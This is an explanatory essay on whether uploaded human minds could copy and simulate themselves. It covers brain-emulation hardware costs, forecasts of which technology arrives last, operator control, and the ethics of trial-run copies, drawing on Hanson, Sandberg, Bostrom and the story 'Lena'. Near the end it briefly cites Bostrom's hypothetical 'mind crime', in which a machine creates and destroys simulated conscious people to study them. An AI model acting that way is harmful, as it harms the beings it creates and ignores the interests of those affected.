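# Whether Uploaded Minds Could Run Simulations of Themselves, and What This Means for Thought Experiments About Uploading

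## What an uploaded mind is and what simulating oneself could mean

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for running a person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in great detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. If the model were good enough, it would think and behave as that person does. An *upload* is a mind that runs as a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, and the *biological original* is the person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has made an upload, but some people write about them because copyable workers would transform an economy, and others because uploads are a good test for ideas about consciousness and personal identity.

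Many thought experiments about uploads also include, often in passing, the ability of an upload to start another running version of itself whenever it likes, watch how that version gets on, and use what it learns. Being software does not by itself give an upload this ability, because of how an upload would come to exist.

### From a brain to a running mind

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides emulating a brain into scanning, translation and simulation. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and image each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software would trace the cells through the stack of images, identify their types and connections, and enter the results in a database. A computer would then combine the database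 with rules for how neurons and synapses behave, and calculate the whole network's activity from moment to moment. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, recording the activity of the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the cells respond.

Slicing destroys the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers also describes gradual and nondestructive routes, but he reports in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that some destructive method is widely expected to work first. If so, an early upload would have no living biological original, and nobody could scan the brain again.

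*Emulation* is stricter than *simulation*. If x(t) is a brain's complete state at time t and I is its input, then one rule, f, gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another, g, gives its outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs, within some tolerance, by whatever means. It emulates the brain only if its states also change by the same rule f. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will track one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

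Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that there is none. An upload who consulted such a model of herself would be simulating herself in a weak sense. The thought experiments involve a stronger sense, in which she runs a second emulation with the same memories and ways of reacting.

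A *saved state* is the stored data from which someone can start or restart an upload. It is in effect a record of x at one moment, together with the model that supplies f. An *instance* is one running process that begins from a saved state and applies the rule repeatedly. A *copy* is a further instance that begins from an upload's saved state. Hanson (1994) observes in *If Uploads Come First*, an early economic forecast, that an upload and its copy are identical at the moment of copying and diverge as their experiences differ.

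The computer can run an instance faster or slower than a biological brain. The *speed factor* is the number of hours an instance lives through in one hour of outside time. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls an upload an "em", one with a speed factor of 1,000 a "kilo-em", and one with a speed factor of one-thousandth a "milli-em". A kilo-em lives through a year in a little under nine hours of outside time, and a milli-em takes about six weeks to live through an hour.

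An upload also needs a simulated or robotic body, and surroundings for that body to act in, to supply the input I. Hanson thinks an upload would probably go mad without some connection to the world, but he expects crude fingers and crude eyes or ears to be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. Holden Karnofsky, in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, likewise supposes that a plain virtual office with a working screen and keyboard would be enough for most remote work.

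Any argument about what uploads could do with copies of themselves assumes that uploads are possible, and most also assume that uploads could be conscious. Both assumptions are contested. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is some level of detail, coarser than atoms, below which the brain's workings can be ignored. Work on human tissue has settled little so far. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample imaged at the resolution of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 identified neurons. Chalmers contrasts biological theories of consciousness, which hold that no computer could be conscious, with functionalist theories, which hold that the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards functionalism. He says he has no settled view on the further question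 of whether an upload would be the same person as its biological original.

### Why being software gives no control over software

A person's thoughts depend on neurons, but nobody can strengthen a chosen synapse by deciding to, or list the cells that hold a memory. An upload would have the same limits, because an emulation reproduces what the brain does, and a brain cannot read out its own wiring or duplicate itself. An upload could raise its arm by deciding to, since the decision would send signals to its simulated body. But deciding to copy itself would do nothing unless someone had built a channel from the upload's actions to the computer running it.

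Hanson treats that channel as an addition. He forecasts backups and copies provided that upload brains get extra wiring that allows a brain state to be cheaply "read out" and "written in". On an ordinary digital computer, much of this capability might already be built in. Sandberg and Bostrom list storage for the original model and for its current state among the basic requirements, so some saved state would very likely exist from the start.

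Authority over an upload's file on the disk belongs in the first instance to the *operator*, whoever controls the computer on which the upload runs, rather than to the upload. Even in the fairly benign future that Karnofsky sketches in the Cold Takes FAQ, where uploads have full legal rights, they continue to exist only while the server's owner chooses to run them, subject to contract. An upload at a virtual keyboard might well be able to type the command that starts a copy, as might a biological person with the same login, but the operator decides whether that login works. A technician with the administrator's password would have more power over the upload's saved state than the upload has.

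### Four abilities under one name

Ada is an upload. An employer offers her a job she could not leave for a year, and she has a week to answer. Before answering, she wants to run a copy of herself.

Ada's wish combines four abilities with different requirements. The most basic is starting a copy, which requires a saved state, a computer with room for another instance, surroundings for the copy to wake up in, and the authority to start it. Hanson calls copying easy when blank hardware is available, but this leaves open how often it would be available. What the first uploads could afford is also a large question. In his earlier article, an upload population explosion depends on whether enough uploads want copies, can pay for them and have permission to make them. Starting a copy would give Ada something like a twin, but it would not by itself help her decide about the job. She would learn nothing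 about the job if the copy woke in another data centre and never contacted her.

She has in mind something closer to a *trial run*: running a copy in a chosen situation to see how it behaves or fares. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky writes that anyone living as software could do this with meditation. They could have a copy meditate, perhaps for several years at high speed, and then take it up themselves if they liked the results. Meditation is an easy case, since the copy needs little more than a quiet room. A job is harder to simulate because it largely involves other people. Ada's copy would need a manager and colleagues who respond to it for a year much as the real ones would, and Hanson expects intelligent simulated characters to usually be prohibitively expensive, even in an economy where uploads do most of the work.

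The copy could instead do the real job, if the employer agreed. But running it faster than the workplace would not help, and Hanson expects most of the first uploads' co-workers to be ordinary humans, so the trial would take a year. To fit it into her week, Ada needs a speed factor of a little over 52 and a simulated office good enough to stand in for the real one. In Hanson's mature upload economy, uploads can instead look at how older copies of themselves have fared in the same line of work, but the first instance of Ada has no older copies.

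A trial run also depends on the copy's cooperation, and the copy will wake up remembering Ada's wish for information, not an agreement to be the experiment. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky has a temporary copy protest to the person who ordered it: "I didn't want to BE the copy!" He thinks copies would often cooperate anyway, because they share the goal, expect a pleasant retirement, or regard themselves and the original as one person. Those are reasonable guesses about some people, but Ada may not be one of them.

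Suppose Ada instead wants to know how she will answer the offer. She could have a copy consider it and see whether the copy says yes. This would be a *self-forecast*, a trial run whose result reaches the upload before it makes the choice being simulated. It requires less simulation in some ways than a trial of the job, since the copy lives through only an evening's deliberation and needs no simulated colleagues. But the copy must finish before Ada decides, so either it must run faster than she does or somebody must pause her while it thinks. Its circumstances must also match hers in every respect that affects the decision. Even then, Ada may not be able to rely on the forecast, because the copy may have decided without seeing a forecast of its own choice.

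The last of the four is inspecting the workings of one's own emulation and understanding them. Ada might hope to skip the copy and open her own files to find out whether she is the kind of person who would hate the job. She may not be able to understand what she finds, because an upload could be made without anyone knowing how its mind works. Hanson compares uploading to *porting* a program, which means moving it to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without knowing how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the same idea as a working hypothesis. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and they could have all of that without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom add that in practice the builders would need a broad understanding of many low-level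 processes, and some of the higher-level ones, to know which data matter and to test the result.

So Ada might obtain a complete printout of her synapses and understand the job no better. Karnofsky makes a similar point about self-improvement in a footnote to his sketches. An upload could change its virtual body at will, but to become "more charming" it would first have to know which changes to its brain would have that effect. Hanson assumes that brains stay poorly understood well into the age of uploads, so nobody can usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks. He allows for shallower access, in which uploads read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. Understanding might grow with time, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. That would help later uploads more than the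 first, and it would come from experiments on running emulations, which somebody would again have to permit.

Ada could have some of the four abilities without the others. An operator could start copies of her and put them through trial runs without telling her, so the operator would have those two abilities and she would have neither. A regulator could let her read her files but forbid her to copy them. She could also receive a long and truthful report from a copy and still not understand why the copy felt as it did.

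### The dispute

Some thought experiments simply assume that Ada can run simulations of herself. Critics object that the first uploads could not do this. An early upload would probably be a single costly process on somebody else's machine, poorly understood even by the people who built it, and an upload that could simulate a year of its life over a weekend would come much later. This objection matters when an author draws conclusions about how real uploads would live, because the ability is then a prediction that may be false. Defenders answer that an author may stipulate whatever a thought experiment requires. If the puzzle is what Ada should conclude from her copy's report, the price of memory chips is irrelevant, and a reader who raises it is *fighting the hypothetical*, which means rejecting the terms of the question instead of answering it. This defence is good, but it covers only what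 the author has actually stipulated. Stipulating that Ada has a copy does not establish that she can forecast her own behaviour, let alone that she understands her own brain.

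## What the first uploads could afford to run

Ada could try out the job through a copy only if a computer had enough fast memory to hold the state of every synapse in her brain and enough processing power to keep updating those states. How much of each it would need depends mostly on how much biological detail an emulation must include, and nobody knows that yet.

### How much computer a brain needs

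In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with this by making a separate estimate for each level of detail. The coarsest models treat whole populations of neurons as units. Finer ones follow individual neurons and the spikes they send. Still finer ones follow the electrical activity in many small compartments of each neuron, and then the chemistry inside those compartments. At each level they counted the parts and multiplied by the memory and arithmetic each part needs. They also worked out when a million dollars would buy enough processing power, assuming the price trends of the time continued.

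| What the model follows | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolites as well | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

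The earlier year in each range follows the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one follows the trend for commodity machines. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical activity is the right level to emulate. Sotala, writing about digital minds' advantages over humans, takes their most likely range to be 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a ten-million-fold difference.

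The optimistic dates have not held up well. On the supercomputer trend, a million dollars should have bought a computer able to run a model of single neurons and their spikes by 2019. That model would need about 15,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Each chip rents for about $2 an hour, so a million dollars would rent that many for about 33 hours.

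In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, including its synapses. They used two kinds of model neuron, one that treats the cell as a single point and one that divides it into five compartments. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same memory per neuron, simulating it would take 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, somewhat less than the 2008 figures. Processing is harder to estimate because most of the computation is in the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses. If updating a synapse takes eight operations and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second, the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

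That is some 700 times less than the 2008 figure, although both are estimates for models of electrical activity inside neurons. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵, or about one per synapse, whereas five per neuron makes 430 billion. Nobody has shown that five are enough. If they are not, the computation required rises by a factor of hundreds, and if the chemistry matters too, it rises by another factor of a thousand, according to the 2008 table.

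The amount of hardware needed also depends heavily on how the simulation is programmed. A simple program updates every synapse at every step, even when nothing has happened there, and fetching the data that often could by itself take several hundred thousand H100s. But cortical neurons fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates change nothing of interest. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives can skip them. It is uncertain how much of this saving would remain on tens of thousands of linked chips. If most of it did, memory would become the main limit. This fits the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains.

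### Ada's bill

If memory is the limit, we can roughly estimate the price of running Ada from the memory she needs. Suppose each synapse takes about 20 bytes, including the data needed for learning. Her 170 trillion synapses then take up about 3.4 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one instance of Ada needs roughly 40,000 chips. Discarding her weakest synapses might reduce that to about 10,000 without harming her, though nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, one instance would cost about $80,000 an hour, or $20,000 with the weakest synapses discarded.

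These chips could perhaps run her at up to five times the speed of a biological brain. The program advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At a speed factor of 5, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip carries about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for their arithmetic, which leaves nine for passing spikes between chips. At a speed factor of 10, each step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic but cost more money, and at a speed factor of 100 a step lasts one microsecond, about the time a message takes to make a round trip across the network. The kilo-em, with its speed factor of 1,000, would therefore need a different kind of computer.

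A trial run covering one week of Ada's life would therefore take 33.6 hours at a speed factor of 5 and cost about $0.7 million to $2.7 million. Three hours of deliberation would take 36 minutes and cost between $12,000 and $48,000. The full year in the new job would take 73 days and cost $35 million to $140 million. Ada has only a week, so she could simulate at most five weeks of the copy's life.

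These sums look less extreme next to the cost of running Ada herself. Running her at ordinary speed for the week in which she decides costs between $3.4 million and $13.4 million, so whoever pays for her already spends five times the price of a one-week trial. The copy may not need its own computer. If the operator agreed, a technician could pause Ada, save her state, run the copy on the same chips for a day and a half, and then wake her to read the report. A shortage of hardware would mainly prevent Ada and her copy from running at the same time. If they only wanted to exchange letters, the operator could still alternate between them, running each for an hour.

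Storing a saved state is much cheaper than running an instance. Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, so keeping a saved state of one to 3.5 petabytes for a month costs $20,000 to $70,000, about as much as running it for an hour. Shulman (2010) writes in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* that emulations, as software, "could be cheaply copied". This is true of the data, but running each copy might still be expensive. An early upload could plausibly have dozens of saved states and only one running instance.

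An empty simulated office would add little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses takes several hundred trillion operations a second, which fewer than a dozen H100s could supply. If the copy's manager and four colleagues were also emulations, they would have to be scanned too, and each would cost as much to run as the copy. Running the one-week trial would then cost between $4 million and $16 million.

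A working copy of Ada covers its costs if *s* × *w* is at least *c*, where *w* is the value of an hour of her work, *s* is her speed factor and *c* is the cost of running her for an hour of outside time. A senior professional might bring in $200 an hour. At a speed factor of 5, that makes $1,000 per hour of outside time, but the hardware costs 20 to 80 times as much. Five to seven halvings of the price would close the gap, provided there were work that Ada could do at that speed. Bringing the hourly cost down to $200 would take seven to nine halvings.

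How long that would take depends on which trend in memory prices one accepts. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, so the price halved about every 17 months. At that pace, nine halvings would take 13 years. If each halving took three years, all nine would take 27.

The supply of chips would also be a constraint. Suppose the world has 40 million H100s' worth of AI chips, a plausible figure for the end of 2026, and devotes 1% of them to uploads. That would be enough for 10 to 40 instances worldwide, so Ada's trial run would compete for chips that somebody else needs in order to exist.

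### How good a copy would be

Nobody has yet built an emulation of any animal good enough to serve as a model for Ada. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring diagrams of it since. Modellers have connected simulated worm neurons to a simulated body and environment, and reproduced basic behaviours such as crawling. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced of these models, keeps its synapses at fixed strengths, so it cannot learn. It also doesn't represent any particular worm.

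The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. Researchers have complete, checked wiring diagrams of a female's brain and a male's central nervous system, and whole-brain models have successfully predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. To model a larger piece of mouse brain, researchers have to infer its wiring from general rules. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten aspects of realism, none did well on all ten, and some aspects were missing from every model.

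Researchers have run simulations as big as a human brain to test computers. In 2024, they ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, which was not a scan of anyone's brain, on about 14,000 chips at roughly 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. At that speed, a trial lasting one week of an upload's simulated time would take more than two years.

Most of these models leave out how synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear over minutes, days and weeks, and this limitation matters more to Ada than speed. They calculate only how neurons respond to one another from moment to moment, which neuroscientists understand fairly well. An emulation with frozen synapses could react to its immediate surroundings, but it could not form lasting memories, and its behaviour might remain plausible for only seconds or minutes. That estimate is partly a guess. People who cannot form new memories because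 of brain damage can still hold a conversation and keep much of their personality, although their synapses go on changing in other ways. A frozen emulation would be useless for trying out a job either way, because it would not remember its first morning.

Adding the slow changes to a model roughly doubles the memory each synapse needs, and the price above already allows for this. Finding the rules that govern these changes is much harder. Researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain for hours or days, and the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track such structural changes reliably. Small errors in the rules might not be obvious at first. By analogy with drugs that act on the brain over months, they could leave an upload recognisable but change its temperament or the way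 it learns.

Until the rules are right, a trial run is worthless for learning about the biological original, but Ada can still use one to learn about herself, because she runs on the same flawed model as her copy. If an error in the model makes the copy irritable after a month of office work, it would probably make Ada irritable too. She does have to worry about differences between herself and the copy. An operator trying to save money might run the copy on a coarser model, or leave out the slow changes because the trial is short, and the copy's report would then be about a slightly different person. Very poor models pose no special problem for trial runs, because nobody running on one could follow a job offer for a week.

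### Which technology arrives last

The prices above would apply to the first uploads only if someone made them with the computers of 2026. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put the chance of an emulation before 2040 at 2.4%, and his median date, if emulation is possible at all, was 2064. Chips will presumably be cheaper by then. What the first uploads could afford also depends on whether hardware is the last obstacle to making them. It could be, or it could be good enough long before anyone can scan a brain or turn the scan into a working model.

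If computing power arrives last, a laboratory will already have the scan and the model and will start the first upload as soon as it can find a large enough computer, so there will be little capacity to spare. If scanning or modelling arrives last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and there may be room for thousands more uploads when the first one starts. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) gives a version of this argument that Sandberg and Shulman had presented in a talk. They developed it for artificial intelligence, where a program written late could use the spare computing power that had already built up, a "hardware overhang". Sandberg adds that the same could happen with brain emulations if neuroscience gets stuck.

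In Sandberg's later model, emulation requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. He drew the necessary level of detail, the budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), the future price of computing and the pace of research at random from ranges he thought reasonable. He repeated this 100,000 times. Hardware came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the first one arrived. When hardware came last, the number was between a thousandth and one. Otherwise it was often in the hundreds, and in the most extreme quarter of cases it reached several billion. Sandberg says it's unclear how seriously to take those extremes, which arise when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late.

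The model supports a limited version of the objection to Ada's copy. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, the first upload may cost up to a billion dollars for a single real-time instance. It may also be slow, since Sandberg points out that running at half speed takes half the computing power, so a project could start earlier by accepting a slower mind. A copy of such an upload would be no help with a decision due in a week. But Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a billion-dollar project could reach any given level of processing only 11 to 19 years before a million-dollar one. If prices fell at the rates they assumed, uploads would be scarce for one or two decades and then fairly common.

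Hanson started in 1994 from the opposite case, asking his readers to imagine that cheap computers as powerful as a brain already exist when neuroscientists learn to model its small parts. He describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. If someone lends a copy the price of its hardware, and the copy's wages will cover the repayments and a life worth living, she has no reason to refuse to be copied. The same is true of the next copy. Copying stops only when wages have fallen close to the lowest that any suitable upload will accept, and by then one lawyer's copies could make up a large share of the profession.

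None of this begins until a copy's earnings cover its running costs, and at 2026 prices they fall short by a factor of 20 or more. Hanson argued against delaying uploads for political reasons, because computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay and the eventual change would be more sudden and more unequal. After such a delay, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Hanson's *The Age of Em* mostly describes life after this transition, when computers are already cheap, and says little about the first years.

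We could not tell from the date of the first upload alone which case applied. In the talk with Shulman, early success went with scarce hardware and late success with an overhang. But in the 2014 model, the scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience tended to come earlier than those limited by hardware, partly because Sandberg had assumed that serious research on scanning would start within 30 years. Progress with smaller animals would be a better guide. If hardware is the obstacle, laboratories should be able to emulate a mouse convincingly years before a human, and everyone will see human uploads coming. If neuroscience is the obstacle, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the same point about warning among Bostrom's reasons for thinking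 the order matters.

The evidence from animals so far suggests that enough computing power for emulation arrives before enough knowledge of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on 13 to 25 H100s at a cost of $25 to $50 an hour. The estimate leaves out the links between chips, but a large institute could afford it even if the true cost were a hundred times higher. There is still no mouse emulation because nobody has the wiring diagram. A fly's nervous system fits on a single chip and its wiring diagram is finished, yet the models reproduce only some of its circuits. The worm's wiring diagram has been available for 40 years, and a laptop could hold many copies of its 300 neurons, but we still don't know enough to emulate it. If somebody emulated a mouse now, they could afford to run a second one right away.

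In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be limited by computing power and by money for large scanning facilities. The 2025 paper describes a lack of data as the more fundamental limit. Recordings of activity and maps of structure from the same individual are very rare, and the maps usually leave out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. This counts against Sandberg's result that hardware would be the last requirement met in 56% of scenarios, a figure he called highly dependent on his model. With an older set of computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of scenarios and neuroscience in 51%.

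It would still be rash to assume that the first human upload will have plenty of company. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so cheap hardware for mice does not mean cheap hardware for people. Progress in neuroscience could also make the hardware problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If the answer includes the chemistry inside each compartment, the 2008 table multiplies the processing by a thousand, and a field that had been waiting for data would find itself waiting for computers again. The claim that early uploads could not run copies is therefore a reasonable forecast for one order of events, and the recent evidence leans towards the other. (A thought experiment that simply grants Ada the hardware has no need of either forecast.)

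Ada might not be able to afford trial runs even if hardware were cheap. In Hanson's scenario, competition pushes wages down towards the least an upload can live on, and much of an upload's living costs are for computing. A copy that does contract law can support itself, but one that spends a week in a simulated office to find out whether Ada would like it earns nothing, so Ada would have to cover its living costs from a wage that barely covers her own. Hanson expects uploads in this position to give up whatever does not make them more productive in the long run. Ada might persuade a lender that a week's trial is a sensible precaution against spending a year in the wrong job, but she would find it harder to borrow for a copy she was merely curious about.

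## Who decides whether a copy is run, and what is owed to it

Even if a lender agrees to pay for Ada's trial run, somebody has to start it, and a thought experiment in which uploads copy themselves "at will" may not specify who decides to do so. On an ordinary computer, that depends on permissions. Ada would need read access to her saved state to copy it, the right to start a new process, and either a quota of memory and processor time or the money to rent a machine elsewhere. If the operator objected, she would also need legal standing for a court to hear her complaint.

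Even a kind operator might refuse Ada read access to her own saved state. Hanson expects most uploads to fear "mind-theft", because a thief who ran a stolen saved state could torture or enslave the copy, or get secrets out of it. If Ada can read her saved state, she can also send it somewhere, and a swindler might talk her into doing so.

### Why the first uploads would own little

The laboratory that makes the first upload will probably have paid for the scan, rented the computers and written the software. If the scan destroys the brain, the biological original will probably be legally dead, and her savings will go to her heirs. Unless the law has changed by then, the upload can't own a server or sign a contract with a company that runs one. Its only protection may be a consent form that she signed before the scan.

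The laboratory would also have reasons to make copies that the upload never asked for. A 2025 draft by Randal Koene, summarised by the research organisation Carboncopies, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the ethical problems of emulation. Engineers who are unsure of the rules for Ada's synapses might build several versions of her, keep the one that behaves most like the biological original and delete the rest. If a slightly wrong version can still be conscious, they may have made and ended several people much like Ada before she can request a copy.

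Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat emulated animals. In his example, reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse expresses the same cruelty. By the same reasoning, Ada would be a human research subject. Sandberg also asked whether the makers of a badly flawed human emulation could switch it off or would have to care for it. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, he also asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Such a right would matter to Ada if a technician wanted to pause her for a day and a half to make room for her copy.

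An ethics committee that took the analogy seriously would protect Ada, but it would be unlikely to let her have copies on demand. It would treat her trial run as an experiment on a new human subject, and would want to know who would look after that subject afterwards.

Some early uploads might have more say in whether copies of them are run. In one of Karnofsky's sketches, the first customers are adventurous rich people. A rich customer could set up a trust before the scan to own the computer and pay the technicians. The trustees would be the operator, but the upload's wishes would carry some weight.

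Caplan (2016), an economist who argued with Hanson over *The Age of Em*, expects much worse. He thinks most people won't see uploads as human, so the law won't either. He also thinks humans will at first control which brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. In his scenario, owners run a trial with a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives to excel, to see how much they can do. The owners then threaten all the copies with horrible pain if they do less. Caplan can call this a great outcome for humans because he doubts uploads would be conscious.

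In a comment below Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey objected that an owner who checked on fast uploads once a day would see them only every three or four years of their own time, very unlike the conditions in which slavery worked in the past. But a gap that long requires a speed factor of a thousand or more. At the speed factor of 5 that early hardware might allow, a daily check would happen every five days of the upload's time. Hanson himself answers that low wages would leave slave owners little profit. In the first years, an upload's work might not even cover the cost of its hardware, so nobody would keep one for its labour. A company would keep one at a loss to learn from it, and one obvious way to do that is to run copies in chosen situations.

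### "Lena"

The best-known picture of an upload in this position is qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first human brain scan that could run without quickly crashing. In the story, researchers make the scan in 2031 from the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. For years laboratories get his permission before they copy it. When he learns that people have been sharing it without asking him, he tries to stop them, but the courts rule that he has no right to control its use. Strangers go on to run enormous numbers of copies for research and dull work.

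The instances have no more say than Acevedo does. Each one wakes from the same saved state, in the hopeful mood of a man who has just volunteered for a famous experiment, which makes it unusually cooperative. When an instance tires or despairs, the operator can end it and start another that remembers none of this, and no instance can warn the next. Here only the operators can do what thought experiments let an upload do with copies of itself.

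Mercator (2023) writes in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* that qntm used the ethics of uploading to explore dehumanisation and automation, so “Lena” is weak evidence about how real uploads would live. Its plot also depends on cheap hardware, which may not be available in the first years of uploading. Its legal premise is more plausible, since courts would only have to treat a brain scan as data.

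In another piece of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, the narrator, LoadBear, is an upload who wants strangers to run him. He lets anybody download his saved state in 2040, because backups scattered around the world make his permanent deletion less likely. In return, whoever runs a copy must not torture it, must let it contact at least one outside body on a list, and must give it a reasonable chance either to pay off the cost of starting it or to go free. LoadBear admits that an operator could ignore these terms but argues that a copy who is cut off from the world will have no reason to cooperate. That gives a copy reasonable protection from an employer, but none from somebody who wants to see how it behaves under stress, because that person can learn from its refusal to cooperate.

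### Copies made for a task

In other accounts, the uploads themselves order short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs". An upload makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur retires or ends by the close of that day. Many of its tasks take about an hour of its own time. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody who carries on afterwards has learned anything from doing the task. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in his mature upload economy. He expects uploads to see a spur's ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, whereas Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, uses the word "die".

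Selection may explain much of that calm attitude. In Hanson's forecast most wages go to the copies of about a thousand people, and someone who panicked at the thought of ending after an hour would be a poor candidate for that group. The contentment of spurs is therefore weak evidence about Ada's copy, and it may not even show that spurs are well treated. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative principles for uploads and artificial intelligences, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented.

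In Karnofsky's example, the temporary copy is an ordinary person who will exist for only a day. You decide to have a copy help with a report, and you half listen while a company explains the procedure. The next morning you wake in a hotel room with a few streets around it, and on a video call another you explains that you are the copy and asks you to write the first half. You can work today, have dinner with your favourite people and go to sleep, and tomorrow "you" will wake as the permanent version with one day missing. If you refuse, you spend the day in the room, and the same thing happens that night.

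The permanent version offers you a slow retirement among other retired copies only if you hold out, and after that the option of staying on at full speed as a sort of twin. If you choose to stay, neither of you may make a temporary copy again. The company evidently keeps the expensive offers for copies who resist. Karnofsky expects most people would imagine this conversation before ordering a copy, and suggests the company could require a consultation first.

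Retirement may also be worth less than it sounds. Hanson notes that instabilities in the surrounding civilisation limit how long a slow retiree can expect to live. If a copy retires at one-thousandth of human speed and her maker has promised her ten more years of experience, somebody has to keep the computer running for ten thousand calendar years.

### Whether Ada can agree for her copy

If uploads are conscious, a detailed trial run creates someone who lives through it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an extreme case in which a machine simulates huge numbers of conscious people to study their psychology, then destroys them once it has its answer. He calls this "mind crime". Ada's plan is much smaller and kinder, but it also creates a person to find something out.

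Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. Others might say that an exact repeat adds nothing. That would excuse a self-forecast that perfectly matched Ada's own deliberation, but not a trial of the job, because the copy's year differs from anything Ada lives through. If the job would make Ada miserable, a full trial means the copy has the miserable year instead of her. If she would have turned the job down anyway, the trial adds a needless year of misery, and running ten copies to be more certain adds ten such years.

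Ada could reply that she agreed to this, that the copy remembers agreeing, and that people are bound by their earlier promises. Bostrom and Shulman point out that related instances could be more alike than distant stages of one human life, and suggest that they may therefore share some rights and responsibilities. If Ada borrowed money for the trial, perhaps the copy owes part of it.

But sharing a debt is different from having to continue with an experiment. If the copy is the same person as Ada, she is a research subject who has changed her mind, and under research ethics such subjects may normally withdraw. If the copy is somebody else, Ada had no authority to consent for her. Either way the copy may refuse, so her right to do so doesn't depend on solving the problem of personal identity. Ada's agreement still matters because it makes the copy more likely to be content. Bostrom and Shulman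 similarly say that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it.

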